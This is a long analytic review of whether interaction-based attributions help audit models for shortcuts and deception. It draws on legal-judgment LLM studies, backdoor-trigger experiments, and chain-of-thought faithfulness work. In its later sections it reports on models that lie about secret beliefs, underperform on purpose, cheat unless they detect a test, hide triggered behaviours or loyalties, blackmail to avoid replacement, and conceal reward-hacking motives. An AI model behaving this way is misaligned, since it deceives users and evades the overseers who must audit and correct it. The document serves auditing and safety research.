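*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* is the most direct attempt to find bad reasons with interactions. The researchers tested two general language models, Qwen2.5-14B and a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model, and two legal ones, SaulLM-7B for English and BAI-Law-13B for Chinese. They drew 100 random cases for each task, from two English and three Chinese datasets, with ten phrases to mask in each.

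A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers then sorted the phrases by majority vote into three categories. *Relevant* phrases are direct reasons for the judgment, *irrelevant* phrases are not (for example, the time of day or the defendant's mood), and *forbidden* phrases are misleading, typically because they describe somebody else's crime.

The rules for judging an interaction are as follows:

- An AND interaction is reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. Otherwise its whole effect is unreliable.
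- An OR interaction is split equally among its phrases. The shares of relevant phrases are reliable and the rest are unreliable.

The reliable share is the total strength of the reliable effects divided by the total strength of all salient effects, ignoring their signs. The researchers conclude that over half of the interactions represented unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the judgment, even when the judgment was right, but this figure measures the strength of the interactions, not their number. The reliable share ranged from 30.1% to 87.1% across individual cases.

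In their main example, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, injuring him slightly. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel and Charlie dies. SaulLM correctly gives "Assault" as Andy's crime. The study lists these effects on the score for that answer:

| Rule | Verdict of the study | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "slightly injured" | reliable | +0.47 |
| "bit" | reliable | +0.33 |
| "bit" OR "slightly injured" | reliable | +0.10 |
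| "death" | unreliable | −1.04 |
| "with a shovel" | unreliable | +0.93 |
| "injuring" | unreliable | +0.19 |

Over all salient interactions, the reliable share was 41.5% for SaulLM and 44.5% for BAI-Law. BAI-Law answered "Intentional Injury", and "death" had an effect of −0.43 in that model. The researchers take these results as a sign that the models memorise sensitive words, such as those for weapons, and don't work out who did what.

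### Does the legal study need interactions?

All three suspect effects in the table involve a single phrase. They are dividends, which aren't identical to Shapley values, but an auditor could have measured how the model reacts to "death" without analyzing combinations. The only rule in the table with more than one phrase is reliable, and it is also the weakest.

The effects are also weak evidence that SaulLM blamed Andy for Bob's actions. The weight of "death" comes from comparing the AND share of the score in two versions of the case, one with all ten phrases hidden and one with only "death" visible. Neither version shows that Andy chased or bit anyone, so a careful lawyer who had to guess Andy's crime might also use the death as a clue. The auditor needs to know whether the death matters when Andy's own actions are visible. Rewriting Bob's part of the full story so that Charlie survives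 would test that in one query.

The suspect effects also nearly cancel each other out. Together they have a strength of 2.16 but add only 0.08 to the score, while the three reliable effects add 0.90. In 14 of the 15 model-dataset pairings, between 63% and 98% of the interaction strength cancelled out. A reliable share of 41.5% therefore doesn't mean that 58.5% of the verdict rests on bad reasons, though cancelled effects can still matter after an edit.

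The annotation rules strongly affect these scores. In Andy's case, four phrases are relevant, two irrelevant and four forbidden. A model that gave all ten phrases equal weight and used no combinations would have a reliable share of 40%, close to SaulLM's 41.5%. SaulLM scored 76.9% in another case, about a fight, which also had four relevant phrases but had six irrelevant ones and none forbidden. If we pick two phrases at random, an AND rule between them counts as reliable 67% of the time in the fight case and only 31% of the time in Andy's. The model may have reasoned better about the fight, but the rules alone would tend to give that case a higher score.

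Lawyers could also disagree about the labels. The annotators were nearly unanimous on most phrases, though three of the 16 considered Bob's "hit" relevant to Andy. Their view has some basis, since both men are defendants in the text and deceive Charlie together, and many legal systems hold people who commit a crime together responsible for each other's acts.

The reliable share also doesn't measure how often models use bad reasons in ordinary legal work. For the cases about emotional language and occupation, the researchers shortened the facts and then added irrelevant words to see whether the models would react to them. They found that most interactions involved few phrases, which they say challenges the idea that language models can carry out long chains of reasoning. But their prompt asked for the charge in one word, so the models had no chance to write one out.

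### The occupation test

The study's best evidence that SaulLM decides for a bad reason is a case in which two men with a knife rob Andy, a judge. SaulLM answers "Robbery", and it gives the same answer if Andy is a lawyer or a policeman, but it answers "Not mentioned" if he is a volunteer or a programmer.

This is worrying, and it took one query per occupation to find. The researchers had put the occupation into the text themselves, so the interactions didn't reveal an unknown cue. The phrase "a judge" also had a single-phrase effect of +0.19, which could have prompted the same test.

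The interactions add one thing here, a combined cue that first-order scores can't isolate. The combination of the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" had an effect of 0.22 when Andy was a judge and 0.06 when he was a volunteer. Yet the study's rules classify this combination as *reliable*, because "belongings" is a relevant phrase and the occupation is only irrelevant, not forbidden. SaulLM's reliable share in the robbery case was about 81% to 84%, depending on the occupation. That is near the top of the study's range, so an auditor who checked the cases with the lowest reliable share first would have reached this one among the last.

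Marking the occupation as forbidden would fix the classification, but the auditor would have to suspect the occupation already. A changed answer also doesn't always reflect a different judgment. In another case, replacing "lawyer" with "programmer" changed the answer from "Larceny" to "Theft", which are nearly synonyms.

### The altered trolley problem

The trolley example is better evidence that interactions are useful. In Kang and colleagues' version, the trolley is heading *away* from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. GPT-4o mini had to say whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true, and it usually answered "false".

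SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most harmful scores, while SPEX found a negative interaction between them and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues comment that this combination is typical of the original puzzle and that the model "may be over-fit", meaning that it may have recognised a famous problem and given the usual answer.

SHAP did not highlight all four words, possibly because each word's Shapley value combines its shares of many effects. Shapley values split every AND effect equally, so a harmful four-word effect lowers each word's score by the same amount. If "pulling" and "lever" help the model in other ways, those contributions can hide the harm. First-order scores can therefore miss part of a shortcut like this even when no cue's total is exactly zero.

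The later synonym test, in which replacing all four words removed nearly all the errors, supports the four-word finding. It doesn't establish that the model needs all four, since "pulling" and "lever" alone might have been enough. With one synonym for each word, there are only 16 versions of the prompt, so a researcher could test them all, repeating each to average out randomness in the answers. Replacing four other words would serve as a control. Until someone runs these tests, the interaction is a promising but unconfirmed explanation of one old model's errors on one prompt.

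### Can people find a cue that nobody told them about?

A researcher who planted a cue can easily find it in a heat map. Adebayo and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the person looking doesn't know the cue, using three kinds: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They kept only networks that clearly relied on the cue or clearly didn't. Adding the cue to an image switched a "spurious" network's prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and a "normal" network's less than 10% of the time.

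They then compared each heat map with an ideal one that marks only the cue, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. These are the results for the tag:

| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses the tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores it | Dog photographs, network uses the tag | Dog photographs, network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
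| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On dog photographs, the heat maps highlighted the tag about equally well whether or not the network used it. The simplest method highlighted it slightly more when the network ignored it. All the methods performed poorly on the blur.

In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a network that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions. It was 3 with each kind of explanation among people who hadn't been warned about such cues, so the explanations raised some doubt but didn't lead people to reject the network. Among people who had been warned, the median stayed at 3 with SmoothGrad heat maps but fell to 2 with TCAV. TCAV measures how strongly a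 network relies on a concept the user supplies, so it can't help an auditor who doesn't know which concept to supply.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They also found that heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map in a toy task with simple shapes, so the similarity scores in the table above may be unreliable, though the user study doesn't depend on them.

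In their own test, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, then trained a classifier to use the networks' explanations to tell the two groups apart. On networks it had never seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps, depending on the cue, and 80% to 89% with lists of influential training examples. Guessing would give 50%. With heat maps for images from the affected class, accuracy was 84% to 90% even when the cue was absent.

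This is evidence that first-order scores contain signs of a shortcut that people overlook. But the classifier learned from dozens of networks that had the shortcut it was meant to detect, so the cue was unknown only in that no human had to name it. The method would also be hard to use in an audit, because few auditors could train 200 versions of a hospital's model.

Interactions might still do better, but these studies give no reason to assume so. People in the user study inspected one heat map per image. An interaction analysis would have given them a list of dozens of rules, and Kang and colleagues themselves warn that reading interactions by hand can be slow.

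### What the impossibility theorems leave open

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their worst-case theorem, which covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, to shortcuts. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a network responds at all to small changes in some feature, such as the pixels of a watermark. For any such network, there is another that responds differently but in which the feature has the same attribution, so a score of zero doesn't show that the feature is harmless.

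Failures also occur in very simple models, such as functions of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, any complete and linear method gives a score with the wrong sign at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked the attributions on 20 examples per network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at telling whether a feature mattered and whether raising or lowering it would increase the output. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on some simple tables, but no method beat guessing by much on images. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, while an auditor would normally care about larger regions.

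Interactions have the same problem, because masking a feature doesn't show how the network responds to small changes in it. For a hospital tag, the right comparison is between present and absent, but that requires only two scores, v(everything) and v(everything except the tag). Their difference equals the sum of all the dividends that involve the tag, so the auditor needs the separate dividends only to find out which other features the tag interacts with.

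A newer theorem concerns cues that occur together in the data, as shortcuts and valid reasons usually do. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that one closely predicts another. The four-line proof, verified by the proof checker Lean, relies on the fact that equally good models can rank such features differently. For example, if a tag and a real sign of disease nearly always appear together, networks from different training runs may differ in which of the two they mostly rely on.

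This is less of a problem than it sounds for an audit of one finished network, because the auditor can report what that network does without claiming that the finding is stable across retraining. The finding then no longer applies once the developer retrains the network, even on the same data. If interactions describe each network correctly, they would also have to change after retraining.

Finding unknown shortcuts in practice remains an open problem, which *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls a significant challenge for current interpretability methods. One promising approach is to look for patterns across many inputs. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, which groups the heat maps of many images by similarity. A cluster of images whose heat maps all highlight the same corner would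 stand out, even if nobody had thought to check that corner. Bolaños and colleagues similarly look for recurring themes in the sounds behind a classifier's decisions. Both methods start from first-order explanations.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares interactions with first-order scores on planted shortcuts whose exact rule the researchers know. Bastings and colleagues used data with such shortcuts but did not test methods designed for interactions, which they suggest as a next step. Li and Zhang compared networks rather than explanations. The trolley example applies both methods to the same prompt, but nobody knows the model's true rule.

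A fair test could reuse the planted tokens, with separate networks for the "single token", "both", "either" and "exactly one" rules. Texts of up to 14 words would be short enough to compute the interactions exactly, so search errors wouldn't affect the result. Readers of the explanations shouldn't know which tokens were planted. They should try to name the cues, state the rule, and predict what happens when a word is deleted or swapped. Every method should get the same number of model calls and the same amount of the reader's time.

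The test should also include a method that doesn't explain individual decisions. Before *UNMASK* edits any text, it looks for real examples that contain a suspected cue but have a different correct label from the one the cue suggests. If "3 out of 10" is a shortcut to "negative", the classifier should mislabel positive reviews containing that phrase as negative unusually often. A statistical test compares this error rate with the rate for texts without the cue, and *UNMASK* then edits texts to test only the cues that pass.

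This screening needs no masks and works for combinations that a person or program proposes. It fails when the data has no counterexamples, which is also when a shortcut is hardest for the network to unlearn. In that case, an interaction found in the masked scores could suggest which combination to test, and the auditor could write the counterexamples by hand.

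## Can interactions reveal deception?

Masking parts of the input can expose a shortcut, because a shortcut links something in the input to the output. Deception also depends on what the model's internal information supports, which the model's scores on masked inputs don't measure.

### The same denial from a lying model and an honest one

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained language models to hold a secret belief about the user's gender. One version believes that the user is female, and it translates "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine *allée*. When the user asks whether it believes they are male or female, it replies that it has no information about their gender, although it wrote in its reasoning that the user is female.

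An ordinary model could give the same reply honestly. Suppose an auditor masks the words of the direct question in every combination and measures the probability of the denial each time. If the probabilities are the same for both models, their interactions are identical too, as with the two loan networks. The auditor might find an interaction between "male" and "female" in both models, and it would accurately describe both.

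This argument covers only one prompt and one output score. An auditor can sometimes detect a lie from behaviour, as when the translation reveals the secret in a single query. But the evidence there is a contradiction between the answers to two different prompts, while an interaction analysis compares masked versions of the same prompt. If a model behaved like an honest one on every prompt the auditor tried, the auditor couldn't distinguish the two by their behaviour. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about any finite set of tests. It suggests that internal states could distinguish the models, but doesn't claim that current tools can read those states reliably enough.

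Sometimes the contradiction fits inside one prompt. In the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues treat a model's answer without pressure as its belief. If the pressure comes from a sentence in the prompt, the auditor can mask that sentence. Suppose the log odds of a false answer are −3 without the sentence and +3 with it. The pressure has changed the answer, but the model may not be lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show that prompts sometimes appear to change what a model believes. The log odds could rise by 6 whether the prompt persuaded the model or pressured it into lying.

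Smith and colleagues also distinguish strategic deception, which aims to change what someone believes, from a conditioned response. They cite a model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice. An interaction analysis could show that the name "Alice" affects the answer, but the model may have learned only a reflex. An auditor could write a prompt in which Alice already knows the answer, so that lying to her would be pointless. If the model still answers wrongly, a reflex becomes more likely.

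### When a lie depends on several cues

The best argument that interactions can reveal deception is that deceptive behaviour is often conditional, and a condition with several parts is an interaction. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone trains a model to show in response to a trigger. The model normally answers factual questions correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer. When the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with the user instead. The false answer therefore requires both the phrase and a wrong suggestion. Models can also learn conditional behaviour by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes harmful behaviour that models pick up from their training data and show only in certain contexts.

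Suppose a company's chatbot hides a drug's side effects from outsiders who could cause trouble. If the prompt asks about side effects (B) and mentions a journalist (A) or a regulator (C), the chatbot gives a misleading answer, which we score as 1. Otherwise it answers honestly, which we score as 0.

| Visible parts | Score v | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| none, or any one part | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
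| B and C | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 1 | −1 |

The two positive dividends show the two ways to get the misleading answer. The dividend of −1 corrects for double counting when all three parts are present. The Shapley value of B is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each cue gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. These values don't show that either cue is enough when combined with B.

The same Shapley values also fit a very different chatbot, one that misleads whenever B is present or A and C appear together. Its dividends are 1 for B, 1 for A with C, and −1 for all three, which give Shapley values of 2/3 for B and 1/6 each for A and C. The first chatbot answers honestly when an ordinary patient asks about side effects, while the second misleads everyone who asks about them.

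An auditor can tell the two chatbots apart by masking B alone, because only the first then stops misleading. But masking either cue alone doesn't change what either chatbot does, so an auditor who removes one part at a time could wrongly dismiss both cues. Masking every combination of the three parts would reveal the whole rule, so a search method such as SPEX is useful only when the prompt is long and the auditor doesn't know which words to suspect.

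An auditor can find a one-word trigger without using interactions. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) identified the trigger word in nearly every case by combining scores for single words with a check of the model's hidden states.

### Without a trigger, every score is zero

Masking only removes words, so it can't test a trigger that the prompt doesn't contain. If the prompt asks about side effects but mentions neither a journalist nor a regulator, the first chatbot scores 0 on every masked version, so every dividend is zero. If the prompt mentions only the journalist, the auditor can find the interaction between A and B but not the second cue.

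Someone testing the "Quartz ledger:" model from outside would have to guess the phrase, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million two-word phrases. Finding a trigger can still be hard in the worst case even with the weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that deciding whether a given network of ReLU units has a trigger is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and most computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The auditor has to find a pattern that works and confirm that it works on every permitted input. Real triggers may be much easier to find than worst-case ones.

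The auditor also needs to know which output to score. Kang and colleagues score the model's original answer. On a prompt without the trigger, that answer is harmless, so its interactions explain only the harmless behaviour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who knew when a model's hidden loyalty would activate still failed to detect it unless they also knew whom the model served.

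Prompts that resemble the trigger may help an auditor find it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that abandons the user's request and quotes Voldemort when the user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. The paper's detection signal was also unusually strong for ordinary Harry Potter prompts and for prompts showing obsession with other fictional franchises, although neither was the trigger. If the log odds of the hidden output also rise on such prompts, an auditor could use them to search for the trigger. But the paper's signal came from fine-tuning the model, so the experiment doesn't show that masked scores would work.

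Some conditions don't correspond to particular words. One of Cooney and colleagues' models deliberately does badly on questions that are both about maths and in English, which is a true AND condition, but answers normally in any other language. Nearly every word shows that the question is in English, so masking a few words leaves the language obvious, but masking most of them destroys the question. An auditor could expose the behaviour in one query by translating the question.

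In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the prompt. If an auditor masks tokens by replacing each with one placeholder, the length stays the same, so the trigger stays active in every masked version. If the trigger alone determines the output, all interactions between words are zero. Deleting words changes the length, but the behaviour then depends on a count, like the majority vote that needed 386 dividends for only ten parts.

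Masking is better suited to finding bad behaviour that something in the prompt *prevents*. Suppose a model cheats when it has an opportunity (O), unless the prompt also contains a sign that the model is being tested (E). The dividends are 1 for O and −1 for O and E together. The model behaves well on the full test prompt but cheats once the auditor masks the sign. The auditor must be able to recognise cheating, but doesn't need a prompt that already triggers it.

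If a prompt contains only one sign that it is a test, deleting that phrase is enough to reveal the cheating. Real test prompts may contain several signs, and each could prevent the cheating by itself, so the auditor would have to mask them together. A search over combinations could help with this. However, a prompt full of placeholders may itself look like a test. No published experiment appears to use interactions this way. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) works with the model's internal features instead.

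### Experiments with planted triggers

There also appears to be no published test of an interaction index on a language model known to deceive or to underperform deliberately. In the closest experiment, Wang, Dai and colleagues (*When One Modality Rules Them All*, 2026) planted backdoors in InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. Each backdoor had one trigger in the picture and one in the text. The output score measured how much closer the edited picture was to the attacker's target than to the normal result.

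They calculated each trigger's Shapley value and the pair's interaction, or Harsanyi dividend. The table gives the results for models trained on data in which 5% of the examples contained both triggers. The last three columns can be calculated from the others, because a trigger's effect by itself is its Shapley value minus half the interaction.

| Picture trigger and text trigger | Shapley, picture | Shapley, text | Interaction | Picture trigger alone | Text trigger alone | Both |
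|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box, "mignneko" | 0.00 | 0.95 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Eyeglasses, "anonymous" | 0.11 | 0.89 | −0.22 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stop sign, "latte coffee" | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The Shapley values already show that the text trigger accounts for nearly all of the effect. In the second row, the interaction also shows that the eyeglasses have some effect by themselves but add nothing once the text trigger is present. Their Shapley value of 0.11 is the average of those two effects.

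The interaction was negative in all 18 settings, including the nine in which the poisoned examples contained both triggers. So a backdoor with two triggers doesn't necessarily become an AND rule. Training does little to make a network require both triggers unless it also includes examples that pair a single trigger with a normal output. The Voldemort model's training included near misses with ordinary answers, so it would be a better test case for interactions. Wang and colleagues knew both triggers in advance, so they did not have to find the backdoor they measured.

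*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) uses "interaction" differently, to mean the extra effect of giving a triggered prompt to a model with poisoned weights. In one attack, this effect accounted for about 87% of the change in output. Measuring it requires a clean copy of the model and a known trigger, and the measurement doesn't show how parts of the prompt combine.

Other methods try to detect the trigger when someone uses it. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, start with a small set of trusted inputs, on which the model is known to behave normally. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how its loss, a measure of prediction error, changes on each input. If the model processes a new input normally, the loss on that input should rise and fall with the losses on the trusted inputs. The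 loss on a triggered input tends to follow them less closely. On language models, the method separated triggered from clean inputs with an AUC of at least 0.98 across several types of backdoor.

Keenan and colleagues test their method on backdoors because nobody can reliably obtain models that deceive naturally, so it has not yet been shown to work on natural deception. It also requires access to the model's weights. But it could give an auditor a prompt that has already set off the hidden behaviour, which interaction analysis does not provide. The auditor could then use interactions to work out which words in the prompt combined to trigger it.

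### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

When a reasoning model writes out steps before its answer, an auditor needs to know whether the answer depends on those steps. In principle, the auditor can test this by masking different combinations of sentences in the reasoning and scoring the final answer each time. *SalaMAnder* (2025) computes Shapley values for parts of the reasoning in this way, but most studies change one piece at a time.

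In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models, including several leading ones from early 2026. They counted a sentence of a model's reasoning as necessary if removing it changed the answer, and as sufficient if the model gave the same answer when shown only that sentence. When GPT-5.4 judged the sentiment of film reviews, 0.1% of its reasoning sentences were necessary and 98.2% were sufficient. For o4-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, the figures were 88.3% and 1.6%. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like GPT-5.4's "decorative".

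An example with two sentences shows two ways that necessity can be low while sufficiency is high. The question stays visible throughout, and a score of 1 means the model gives its original answer.

| How the model decides | No sentences | One sentence | Both | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Dividend of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | yes | 0 |
| Either sentence is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | no | yes | −1 |
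| It needs both sentences | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | no | +1 |

Only the first model ignores its reasoning, but removing one sentence at a time can't distinguish it from the second. The dividend can distinguish them, and so can a single query with no reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty make a similar comparison by asking for direct answers. Kimi-K2.5 was 94 percentage points more accurate at maths with written reasoning than without it, even though only 1.4% of its sentences were necessary. They conclude that the structure of the reasoning helps but its specific content doesn't. However, the figures would be the same if the content did help but the sentences repeated each other's content.

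Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, come closer to measuring an interaction. They slightly change the numbers in one step, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps changed too. Let N be the step's effect on the probability of the original answer when the earlier steps are intact, and S its effect when they are altered. Their True Thinking Score is

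TTS = ½(|N| + |S|).

Without the absolute values, this average would be the step's Shapley value in a game whose two players are the step and its context. Their interaction would be N − S. A step with N = 0.4 and S = 0 works only together with the earlier steps, while one with N = 0 and S = 0.4 can replace them. Both score 0.2, so the average doesn't distinguish them.

Low scores are more informative because they mean the step had little effect in either context. On competition maths problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did over 30% of those written by the much larger Kimi-K2.6.

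Another approach is to cut the reasoning short and ask the model for its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence, using three models on four sets of problems. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, on average around the middle of the reasoning. When they altered 20% of the numbers before that point in one model's reasoning, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. They left out problems that the model could solve without reasoning, so the results don't show how often reasoning is unnecessary from the start. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, could read the final answer from two larger models' internal activations well before the written reasoning revealed it, especially on easy questions.

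An auditor using these tests can mistake the place where a model writes its answer for the place where it works the answer out. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted the last third of worked maths solutions and gave them to a model with 3 billion weights. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended by stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that statement. Larger models followed a wrong final line less often, and one with 32 billion weights did so only about 1% of the time.

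*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) found that copying still affected accuracy. Hiding only the answer within the reasoning reduced accuracy on a hard maths competition from 91.3% to 73.3%, and hiding every digit reduced it to zero. An auditor who masks reasoning sentences should first remove any explicit statement of the answer, because otherwise the largest effect may only show that the model can copy.

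### Resampling instead of masking

Deleting one sentence from a model's reasoning is a poor test of an idea's importance if the model would have written the idea anyway. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore let the model continue from each point in its reasoning 100 times, and compared its answers when it wrote the original sentence with its answers when it wrote something different. In 20 solutions to ten hard maths problems, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than calculations.

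In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling to study a test in which models blackmail someone, apparently to avoid being replaced. For each of four models, they took 20 cases of blackmail and resampled until a given idea no longer appeared anywhere in the reasoning. Removing statements about self-preservation barely changed what the models did, while removing plans had a larger effect. An auditor who believed the stated motive would probably have misunderstood the behaviour.

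They also found that inserting handwritten sentences had small and unstable effects compared with alternatives that the model wrote itself. A placeholder is even less natural than a handwritten sentence, which is a reason to distrust interactions computed by masking the reasoning. But resampling doesn't fit the interaction formulas well, because changing the third sentence also changes everything after it, so there is no fixed list of parts to hide. It would also take a lot of computation. The average solution in Bogdan and colleagues' study had 144 sentences, which form 10,296 pairs, so 100 continuations per pair would mean over a million for one solution.

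### Unfaithful reasoning and lies

Unfaithful reasoning can mislead an auditor without the model lying, because the model may not represent anything it says as false. A step that has no effect on the answer may still be true, and the model may write it only because its training examples contained similar steps.

Macar and colleagues' experiment with hidden hints comes closer to deception. They chose 40 multiple-choice problems on which a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, made a model more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each problem, they took a case where the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They copied growing portions of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

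So the answer did depend on the written reasoning, which the hint had biased. An auditor who masked only the reasoning sentences would correctly find that they mattered, but would miss the hint's effect on them. Masking the hint as well could reveal that effect. Even then, the auditor wouldn't know whether the model had any internal information about the hint's influence, and so would have no evidence that it concealed anything.

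The model with the secret belief about gender is the opposite case. In its reasoning, it states the belief and its plan to deny it, then denies it in its reply. If the reply depends on that plan, the reasoning is faithful even though the reply is a lie. High dependence on written reasoning is therefore no evidence of honesty.

Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 13 models whose beliefs they had verified. The most accurate detector was a language model that read the tested models' written reasoning. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5. The other three, which used internal activations or the probabilities of follow-up answers, reached 0.50 to 0.65. The comparison favours the detector that read the reasoning, because the researchers had also used that reasoning to verify the models' beliefs. A model that planned its lies without writing them down would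 be much harder for this detector to catch, and masking the model's written reasoning wouldn't reveal the plan.

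## Does circuit analysis serve an auditor better?

If a model plans a lie without writing the plan down, the plan exists only in the numbers its layers pass to one another. Circuit analysis is an attempt to interpret those numbers, as in the example where a model gets from Dallas to Austin through an intermediate step that represents Texas.

### Tracing a circuit

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. Many neurons in an MLP layer respond to several unrelated things. To get features that each match a single concept, researchers train a second network with many more units, few of which are active at once. A *sparse autoencoder* learns to rebuild the model's activations (its internal numbers) from features. A *transcoder* learns to turn an MLP layer's input into its output, so it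 can replace that layer.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer. Their largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, has 30 million features. To explain one output, they build an *attribution graph*:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record which features are active, typically about a hundred per token.
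2. Add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real layer's output. Hold the attention patterns fixed, so that each token draws on the same earlier tokens as in the original run.
3. Calculate how strongly each feature s drives each later feature t. This is A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t), where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The total input to a feature is the sum of the edges leading into it.
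4. Prune the graph. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.
5. Group features with related meanings, label the groups, then suppress or boost them in the original model to test the account.

After step 2, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model. As with dividends, this match is no evidence for the explanation, because the error nodes correct whatever the features get wrong. Without those nodes, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the model on only half of the test prompts. The researchers had left out the easiest prompts, so the match rate on ordinary text would probably be higher.

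The evidence therefore has to come from the interventions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) tested the Dallas example by suppressing the "Texas" features and activating "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a memorised association alongside the two-step route. An interaction between "capital" and "Dallas" would combine the two routes into one number.

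### A stated method that the model didn't use

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph has two main paths. One approximates the answer, and the other uses the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph showed no sign of this.

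Masking the numbers would show that the answer depends on both, but that would be true whichever method the model used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add through one process and to explain addition through another, and that it learned the explanations by imitating its training data, so its false account isn't necessarily a lie.

The researchers also asked the model to calculate a hard cosine and multiply it by 5, and gave it a user's suggested final answer of 4. The graph showed the model working backwards from 4 to a cosine of 0.8. An auditor could learn most of this with much less work by changing the suggested answer. When the researchers did so, the model's written working changed to reach the new answer. The graph also shows the division by 5, which is hidden in the written working. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External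 Discrepancy* (2026) proposes a general method for detecting such cases by tracing circuits for selected tokens of a model's written reasoning.

The most relevant example for an auditor is a model that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The training also penalised the model for mentioning those flaws. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the flaws that was active in all 100 short chats, but in only one when they removed the chat formatting. One supposed flaw was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the feature and related ones reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

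The prompt was "Write a one-line poem", so no combination of its words could have revealed the motive. The graphs also helped to distinguish behavior driven by the hidden goal from habits that training had directly rewarded. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, one such habit, most of the effect bypassed the features for the flaws. But the researchers had two advantages that an auditor looking for an unknown goal would lack. They knew the hidden goal before they started, and they had trained their transcoder on text that included the documents describing the flaws.

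### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even those explain only a small part of what the model was doing.

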